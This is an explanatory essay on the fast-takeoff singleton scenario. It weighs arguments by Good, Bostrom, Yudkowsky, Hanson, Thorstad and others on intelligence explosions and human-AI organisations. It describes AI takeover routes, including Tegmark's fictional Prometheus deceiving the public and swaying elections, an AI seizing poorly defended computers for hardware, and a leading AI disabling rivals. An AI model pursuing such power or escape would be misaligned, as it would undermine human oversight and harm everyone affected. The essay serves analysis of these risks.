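# Fast AI takeoff by a single organisation: the singleton scenario and the case for and against it

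## The scenario and the terms used to describe it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to threaten its position. Some researchers think that AI could bring one about quickly. In their scenario, an organisation whose AI systems help to build better AI systems pulls ahead of its competitors, uses its lead to develop new technologies, and becomes the only top-level power in the world. Others expect a slower transition shared by many companies and states. The debate began decades ago as speculation about machines that nobody could yet build, but it now also concerns existing systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

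### A fictional example

The physicist Max Tegmark wrote a detailed version of the scenario for his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and the magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, has built an AI named Prometheus that is weak at many things but very good at programming AI systems. The team sets it to redesign itself at nine on a Friday morning. The first new version is ready within an hour, and the fifth, ready by two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's benchmarks. A later version can do about half the kinds of small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. The team runs it on rented cloud computers, does the tasks under false names and earns more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. It can earn up to about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

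The team next starts a media company. Prometheus makes all of its animated series, which bring in $10 million a day after one month and over $100 million a day after three. The money pays for data centres and for engineers in several countries, who receive research reports that Prometheus has written but that seem to come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years the engineers are producing better computer hardware than any made before, which the team reserves for Prometheus. The team sells other inventions through front companies whose common ownership is secret: a South Korean battery, a Finnish solar panel, and a German wire that superconducts at room temperature.

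Within a year of launching Prometheus, the team adds free news channels, which it uses first to win the public's trust and then, from about two years after the launch, to persuade people. Candidates Prometheus has picked win elections in one country after another, an aid body named the Humanitarian Alliance takes over the work of governments, and coups or uprisings remove the few rulers who resist, until a single power runs the planet.

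The story is fiction, and Tegmark attaches no probability to it. The AI improves within hours, but the hardware takes two years and the political takeover longer still. People also do much of the work. The team makes the plan and keeps Prometheus off the internet for fear that it will escape, while hired engineers test and build what it designs. The story is therefore somewhere between a version of the scenario in which an AI does the work alone and one in which the leader is an AI-augmented organisation. This term means a company, laboratory or state body in which people and AI systems work as one unit and the AI does much of the work.

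### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the single top-level agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

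Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts some cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept the code and can monitor each other's compliance, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the code and its adherents together form a singleton. A singleton could also form if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values.

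This makes the concept much broader than world government, which is one type of singleton among many. Even a government that ruled all of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain a vast number of people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules and be almost invisible in daily life. According to Bostrom, all these singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. This ability is also why a singleton might be worth having, though a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once.

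Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but judges it "more likely true than not". The main support is historical: human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom adds that some technologies, such as better surveillance, would help a singleton to form, while others, such as cryptography, could hinder one that relies on central control. The extrapolation from history is loose, since the trend has reduced the number of top-level powers but never to one. The hypothesis also sets no date, so a person could accept it without expecting a singleton in the next thousand years.

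### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

The Omega Team's plan rests on an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

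Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, the pace of improvement depends on how much better each new machine is and how long each round of design takes. If the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years. If instead every round takes the same time but adds half as much ability as the last, the machines keep improving, but their total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. Good estimated neither quantity. The closest his paper comes is a remark about cost, made in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because people can already make brains by having children. Good answered that if a machine could match ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for twice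 the cost.

Good also thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Until such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, an early sketch of the AI-augmented organisation. The paper does not cover which country or company would own the machine, or whether others would soon have one too.

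Later writers distinguish the feedback loop from its possible result. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. An *intelligence explosion* is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by the loop. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses Google to illustrate that a loop can have almost no effect. Suppose Google makes finding things on the web 10 percent faster. If its own staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom calls the point at which the loop becomes strong enough for the system's own work to drive most of its further improvement *crossover*.

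Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce of the company that runs them. This workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The loop requires only that AI take over a growing share of research work, whereas Good's process could not start until a machine surpassed everyone at everything.

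The loop can run through hardware as well as software. New chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately. Much of the current debate therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration on existing chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as the classic case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could keep accelerating even if hardware did not improve.

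*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length have changed a great deal. In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) imagined an AI reaching radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". According to Grace's summary, his 2014 book of the same name divides takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, based on how hard he thought AI would be to improve. Much of the argument depends on the short time spans because, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out, a takeoff of hours or days would leave existing institutions effectively no time to impede or check the AI.

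Recent writers use longer periods. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* considers a vast improvement in AI over months to years. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of advances into months or less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the chances that AI would compress at least three years of progress, or at least ten, into one year or four months.

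The newer definitions also measure a different quantity. Bostrom timed the passage from one level of ability to another. Forethought and Chan and colleagues compare AI progress with its earlier pace, so ten years of progress in one year is a tenfold speed-up, whatever level of ability it starts from or reaches. An explosion that lasted eight months would be only a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, yet many people today would call it fast. Everyday usage is less precise still. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's essay, treats "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" as names for the same event. In both the older and newer senses, a fast takeoff is too quick for rivals and institutions to respond. In a gradual takeoff, the change takes years or decades, and AI has large effects on the world economy before it is far beyond human ability.

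Speed matters here because it might give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. People disagree about how large that lead would have to be. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. One argued that the team need not outproduce the world, since overpowering the world's armies might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase in output would give the team only a modest fraction of world production, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to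 treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

### Four claims that can come apart

In the 2009 essay Bostrom contrasts a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar". A *multipolar outcome* is a future in which several powerful actors remain and none can dominate the rest. The pairing is natural, but it leaves out an abrupt transition with many survivors and a gradual one that ends in a single power. Both are possible, because the singleton scenario joins four separate claims:

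- AI research accelerates.
- The acceleration yields new technologies.
- One actor keeps the lead.
- The lead becomes lasting control.

Research on AI could accelerate without a similar increase in inventions. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators enforce rules. Tegmark avoids part of this problem by having Prometheus work out the next steps in advance, so that the engineers skip most of the trial and error that real research depends on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, also separates how fast AI gains ability from how fast it transforms the economy. It describes "economic skeptics", some of whom expect very capable AI soon but don't expect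 the economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

A fast takeoff could also happen without leaving one organisation in front. *Diffusion* is the spread of ideas and technologies from the leader to others, whether by sale, copying, leaks, theft or independent discovery, and Chan and colleagues note that it could help to preserve checks on power. The Omega Team is unusually successful at preventing it, since no competitor learns what Prometheus is or builds its own. If three laboratories instead automated their research within a few weeks of one another and then sped up at the same rate, each would make years of progress in months. The takeoff would be fast, but all three would still be competing at the end of it.

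A clear lead need not end in control. The United States alone had atomic bombs in 1945. In the discussion of Grace's notes, one participant thought it could have used them to dominate the world, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States did not try, and its monopoly ended without a singleton. Grace added that any small group inside the country would have found it hard to take over the world this way. A private company also has to contend with its own government. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources unpunished. Tegmark's characters hide their work because they expect powerful governments to shut them down or steal the code.

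Finally, a singleton could form without a takeoff. Bostrom describes a route in which support for a common authority grows slowly, as problems that no state can solve alone become more pressing. States could build this authority by treaty over a century. A catastrophe might speed up the process, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Evidence for the singleton hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence for a fast takeoff, and someone who thinks world government is unachievable may still have reason to worry about a laboratory that gets far ahead in AI.

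The fast scenario needs all four claims to be true, so its probability is the product of four numbers: the chance that AI research accelerates, the chance that new technologies follow if it does, the chance that one actor keeps the lead if both of those happen, and the chance of lasting control if the first three happen. For illustration, someone who puts each at 70 percent gets about 24 percent for the scenario. Someone who uses the same numbers but puts lasting control at 10 percent gets about 3 percent. The claims are not independent, because a sharper acceleration leaves rivals less time to catch up. Someone who revises their estimate of speed should therefore usually revise their estimate of the lead.

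## The case that a self-improving AI would put one project far ahead

The people who first argued for a fast takeoff thought it would also produce a single leader. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument more systematically. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were thinking mainly of an AI that works alone once its makers have brought it to about human level.

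### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local takeoff

Yudkowsky used "FOOM" to mean a gain in ability that is fast, local and very large. It would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and would happen inside one AI rather than across a whole economy. The AI would become far more intelligent than anything else on Earth, and could soon deliver technologies that would take people decades to develop. Yudkowsky's example was molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of single molecules), which the AI might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected mainly to the claim that the gain would be local.

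Yudkowsky drew his evidence from the history of brains and human culture. Natural selection improved brains through small random changes over hundreds of millions of years, and he saw no sign that progress slowed as brains became more complex. For example, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet people build things far beyond the abilities of any chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this "lightly suggests" that ability can jump once a design passes some threshold. He admitted that the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many smaller changes to have added up.

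Human culture then advanced much faster than brains had. Brains have hardly changed in the past ten thousand years, but in that time people discovered farming, specialised work and science, each of which made later discoveries easier. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, whereas people with roughly constant brains produced exponential or faster growth in technology. However, they could not use that technology to redesign their brains.

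An AI would not have this limitation. If its programmers ask it to write a better version of the algorithm that stores its memories, and it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and do the next job better. Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of owning a bond. An investor who spends the interest of $10 a year has received $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly (y = mt). An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets exponential growth (dy/dt = my). Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to be faster still, because technological progress was already exponential before it was used to improve the minds producing it.

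The ability to improve itself doesn't guarantee that an AI will undergo an intelligence explosion. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify some of its own problem-solving rules, but it stalled after a few improvements. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster only once. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.0006. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either fizzle or explode, and that a smooth takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

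An AI just below the threshold might cross it by acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that ran on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it had planned. It could rent more computers, or take over badly defended ones on the internet. If 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the work would still take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware too.

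Yudkowsky argued that billions of people with their own computers could not keep up with a self-improving AI, partly because many minds do not add up to one better mind. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do a person's work. Similarly, he thought a thousand scientists who had between them read every paper in a field would be no match for one mind that had read them all and could connect their contents directly.

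He also thought improvements would be hard to share. The AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs, so knowledge or code from one was usually useless in another. Even two copies of the same program that had each formed their own ideas about an apple would store those ideas in forms the other could not read. So an AI's improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay inside it. Human brains could not take them in. Hanson replied that this scenario required extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

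### Bostrom's speed equation

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from the AI itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort a given improvement takes. Progress is fast if people or machines put in a lot of skilled work, if improvements are easy, or both.

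Bostrom thought AI might become easy to improve at about the human level. One missing insight might have held the whole field back until then, or an AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but vastly faster, might absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project could also buy more computers as soon as its program was worth running on them. The effort going into improving the AI would grow too, at first because a promising system attracts money and staff. After crossover, when the AI did most of the work on itself, any gain in intelligence would also make it better at improving itself further.

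Growth after crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a finite date, though physical limits would intervene earlier. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows with the square of time, so it keeps increasing but each doubling takes longer than the last.

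The last case is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode. In this simple model, growth continues without exploding if recalcitrance rises as any fixed power of intelligence, so a smooth takeoff does not require the exponent to have one exact value. That takeoff might still be too fast for people to follow, since the equation does not determine whether the first doubling takes a year or an hour.

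### What a six-month lead is worth

In Bostrom's example of crossover, intelligence doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the AI also contributes to the work, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The table applies these assumptions to two projects that follow the same path six months apart and learn nothing from each other. Each AI's intelligence at crossover is set to 1.

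| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.85 | 1.70 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.17 | 2.41 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 25.5 | 3.23 | 7.9 |

The follower is always six months behind the leader. Before crossover, this puts the leader's AI only 26 percent ahead. By month 17, the leader's AI is almost eight times as intelligent as the follower's, because six months of work achieves much more by then.

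Bostrom gave a simpler example, in which a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from the human level to crossover and three more to superintelligence. If one project starts six months before its nearest rival, it reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches crossover. It could use this time to disable the rival project and make its own position permanent.

Both examples assume that only the leader benefits from its gains. Katja Grace pointed out that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Rivals can use much of the same outside work, so a project gains a large lead only if it reaches crossover well before they do.

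### Leads in past technology races

To estimate how far apart rival projects are likely to be, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The approximate gaps between the first and second country were:

- atomic bomb: 49 months
- hydrogen bomb: 36 months
- satellite launch: 4 months
- human spaceflight: 1 month
- intercontinental missile: 4 months
- missile with several independently aimed warheads: 60 months

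He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical for strategically important technologies. Older secrets lasted much longer (China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years), but ideas now spread faster.

The argument for a single winner depends on how the gaps between projects compare with the length of a takeoff. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or a few years could produce either result. He added that an AI might keep its secrets better than a human organisation, since it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

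The comparison is convincing for the very short takeoffs that Yudkowsky had in mind, because even the one-month gap in human spaceflight is longer than a takeoff of hours or days. It is unconvincing for a takeoff of about a year, because three of the six gaps were four months or less, and in those races the second country would have started its takeoff well before the first had finished. The leader would then need the sharp acceleration after crossover to pull far ahead. Six races between the same two governments are also a small sample, and in many of them spies helped the country that was behind.

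### Thorstad's objections

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both assume that an AI's intelligence can grow very quickly for a sustained period. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects this assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, arguing that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. Ordinary exponential growth would not be enough, since an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Faster growth tends to stop. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

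Some of Thorstad's reasons for expecting a slowdown concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. These points count heavily against a takeoff in hours, but a tenfold speed-up would still be an intelligence explosion in the more recent sense. Yudkowsky also accepted in 2008 that physics sets limits, but argued that they don't affect his prediction if they are far above the level of the human brain.

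Another reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the researchers. Bostrom can reply that growth may still be fast if effort rises more quickly than difficulty, as he expected it to after crossover. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for the easy gains to run out at about the human level rather than far above it. Neither reply includes a measure of how fast difficulty rises.

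Thorstad also found a mistake in the 18-month example. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware, as though constant effort had produced it. Economists estimate that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had been rising.

This correction changes less than it seems to. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, so the yearly gain was about three million times larger at the end than at the start, while the effort was 18 times larger. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, and by that measure it fell about 165,000-fold, nearly as steeply as he had assumed. If an AI's contribution to research grew in proportion to its hardware capacity, the equation would still give explosive growth.

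Thorstad's best objection is that intelligence might not grow in proportion to computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues, whose survey he cites, found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. But this result depends on the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Because intelligence has no agreed unit, neither side can settle the matter this way, and researchers have more recently measured instead how much research it takes to make AI software more efficient.

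Thorstad is right that Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy improvements mostly describe things that could happen. He grants that an AI could learn a lot from the Library of Congress, for example, but notes that humanity already has the library, which has "only taken us so far". *Superintelligence 6* also questions whether attention speeds up research as much as Bostrom assumed. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but Grace found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress.

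The objections do not show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad softened them before publication. The working paper called the growth assumptions implausible, while the published version calls them "undersupported" (Thorstad 2024). He was still arguing against the hypothesis in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025. A singleton may also require much less than an explosion. An organisation might get a decisive advantage from an AI only somewhat better than people at weapons research or strategy, if it had that AI well before anyone else.

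### What deep learning changed

Since 2012, most progress in AI has come from deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on large amounts of data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate, compares their predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before emulations of scanned human brains. He was also right about Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising but modern AI systems do not need. The essay still rates Hanson's predictions as probably a little better overall, because Yudkowsky was wrong on several points that matter for a local takeoff.

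In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly comparable to a human one, although he said he had no real numbers behind the estimate. Deep learning took off when the developers of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months. Better algorithms helped, but the gains came largely from running older methods on a larger scale rather than from a sudden insight into how intelligence works.

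The need for so much hardware makes a surprise takeoff by a few people in a basement much less likely. It also removes most of the untapped resources that were supposed to make improvement easy at the human level. A commenter on Grace's notes asked why an AI that could read at superhuman speed would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Language models did read most of it first, because they learn from text. A project that already uses an enormous computing cluster also cannot cheaply buy a thousand times more computing power. This possibility was one of Bostrom's reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff.

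Christiano's figure for the productivity gain a billion-dollar team would need to outcompete the world is 10,000-fold. By the same arithmetic, however, a company that spent $100 billion would need only about a 100-fold gain. Deep learning has therefore made the leader easier to identify in advance, but it has also reduced the gain the leader needs.

Yudkowsky's prediction about sharing has also held up poorly. AI developers have mostly settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for text often also helps with speech or images. Developers reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes combine two related networks by averaging the numbers inside them. Hanson expected this kind of convergence. Incompatible designs no longer protect a leader's gains, though companies can still keep their methods secret.

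In 2008 Yudkowsky also listed outcomes that his theory ruled out. In one, an AI does little to modify itself, and programmers push it to the human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond. It keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress so far has followed the early part of this path. Companies have made neural networks steadily more capable, mainly with more hardware, more data and better training, and nobody fully understands how the networks work inside.

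In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded part of this, writing that deep learning had scaled up and become general much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that events can be more extreme than his theory requires, not as a reason to expect a gentler takeoff. He allowed that an AI's ability might rise sharply before any self-improvement begins, just because developers use more computing power or train it for longer. But he still expected a runaway process once an AI became capable enough. He thought an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly meet that threshold, and a less capable one might.

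The concession makes a sudden advance easier to imagine, but it weakens the case that only one project would make it, because any company with enough money can buy chips and train for longer. The claim about a later threshold is harder to test. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. If he was right, progress should stop being smooth soon after AI systems, which already write most of their makers' code, can do the rest of the research too.

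## The case that an organisation of people and AI could pull ahead

Yudkowsky's FOOM starts when an AI can do AI research without people. A company can start earlier by giving AI the work it does well, keeping people on the rest, and using the time saved to build better AI. In this version of the scenario, the whole organisation improves itself, including its staff, AI systems and working methods. It also begins with assets that Yudkowsky's AI would have to acquire, such as data centres, money and a legal right to operate.

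### Engelbart, Vinge and Bostrom

The idea goes back to Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he argued that people's ability to solve problems depends on their language, tools, methods and training as well as their brains. His strategy, which he called *bootstrapping*, was for a group to build tools for its own work and then use them to build better tools. His team at the Stanford Research Institute wrote its programs and reports on the same system it was developing. In 1968 the team demonstrated this system, which had a mouse, links between documents, and a way for people at different sites to work on a text together.

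In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence might come from people working ever more closely with computers, an approach he called *intelligence amplification*. He thought this would be easier than building a superhuman machine from nothing. In his view, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Among other research, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

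Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes "networks and organisations" among the possible paths to superintelligence. If better institutions and software link enough ordinary minds, the system as a whole might far outperform any that exists today, without any individual becoming cleverer. However, Bostrom doubted that even radical reform could produce more than a slow takeoff, because the people who run organisations work at human speed. In his speed equation, recalcitrance is high on this path, since an enormous effort to make organisations work better raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

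Hanson brought up Engelbart's laboratory in the 2008 debate as a real team that had used its own tools to improve its tools without overtaking the world. Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak. A mouse and a screen help people to write down an idea and share it, but people still have to think of the idea with the same brains. Each round of tools therefore made the next only slightly quicker. The laboratory's gains also spread beyond it, as several of its staff moved to Xerox's research centre in the 1970s and other companies eventually sold products based on its ideas.

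Other critics of the fast scenario think self-improvement of this kind is common. Companies reorganise their management, train their staff and write software for their own use, and a large technology company already does much of its work in data centres. If this could lead to a sudden leap, some company or state would probably have made one by now. These critics expect machines to keep replacing one human function after another, and the organisations that use them to keep improving gradually.

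The historical record is good evidence about organisations that could improve everything except the minds doing the work. A company cannot copy its best researcher, so it has to find new ones and train them for months or years. Once AI can do part of the research, the company can run as many copies of the AI as its chips allow and improve every copy by switching to a better model. This removes Yudkowsky's objection to Engelbart's loop for the work that AI can do, but Bostrom's objection still applies to the rest.

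Organisations also differ from single minds in how well they use their abilities. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments in which groups mostly outperformed individuals at puzzles, mazes and estimates. Larger groups did not always do better. In a 1952 experiment, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. A 2010 study found that a group's results depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence.

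A reader argued in a comment under the article that corporations are not superintelligences, because they persist in mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses its chief executive, even though investors had recognised the problem for years. An organisation with excellent AI could waste it in the same way. But it could still pull ahead despite such mistakes, because its rivals are organisations too and are prone to them as well.

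### Cyborg periods

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who study the strategic effects of AI, divide the transition to AI in each field into three stages. In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, which helps a little at most. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the *AI period*, people contribute almost nothing or make the results worse. The stages come at different times in different fields, and some fields may skip the middle stage or never reach the last one.

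Chess has been through all three stages. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat teams that included grandmasters, mainly because they were better at directing their programs. Teams of people and computers were therefore still ahead at least eight years after a computer had beaten the best human player. Chess programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

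At the time of writing, Kulveit and Hadshar thought that programming, visual art and trading were probably in cyborg periods, while running a company was still in the human period. They consider a few fields, including AI research, persuasion and the coordination of large groups, especially important because ability in them brings power. The order in which AI transforms these fields also matters. If it improves coordination early, governments and companies might agree on limits before anyone has a commanding lead in research. If it improves research first, they would have to negotiate while one laboratory was already extending its lead.

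Even a short cyborg period could decide who holds power. Teams of people and AI could do things that nobody could do before, and people would still choose the goals. They would also know much more than today's planners about what very advanced AI is like. Kulveit and Hadshar expect that, in these periods, people will make the most important decisions about how to deploy AI, because it may be too late to change course once AI clearly outperforms everyone. If the cyborg period in AI research lasted a year, and one laboratory entered and left it six months before its rivals, that laboratory would have six months with AI researchers that need no human help while its rivals still depended on people.

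This explains why the period matters, but it does not show that one organisation would end it ahead of the others. The amateurs who won in 2005 used programs that their opponents could also have bought. For a lasting lead, an organisation would need better AI than its competitors can buy, or a way of using AI that they can't easily copy.

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal, suggests one way to work in such a period. It aims to use language models to speed up AI safety research without letting them take it over. A language model can continue a text in many ways, so the researcher asks for several continuations, chooses one, edits it and asks for more from that point. A tool called Loom displays the continuations as a tree. The model writes most of the text, while the researcher chooses its direction. Critics replied that the model also influences that direction through the options it offers. One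 doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50 percent, because the person would remain the slowest part.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions. A 2025 trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Among 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

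Both studies tested much weaker AI than companies have now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more recent comparison, on AI research itself. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

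Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, so these moments do not show that Claude has better judgement overall. The two tests fit a cyborg period because each side often has the better idea, and a team that could tell which idea was better would outperform either side alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that this is difficult, and a laboratory might keep its people involved for some time after they had stopped helping.

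### Amdahl's law and the pressure to remove people

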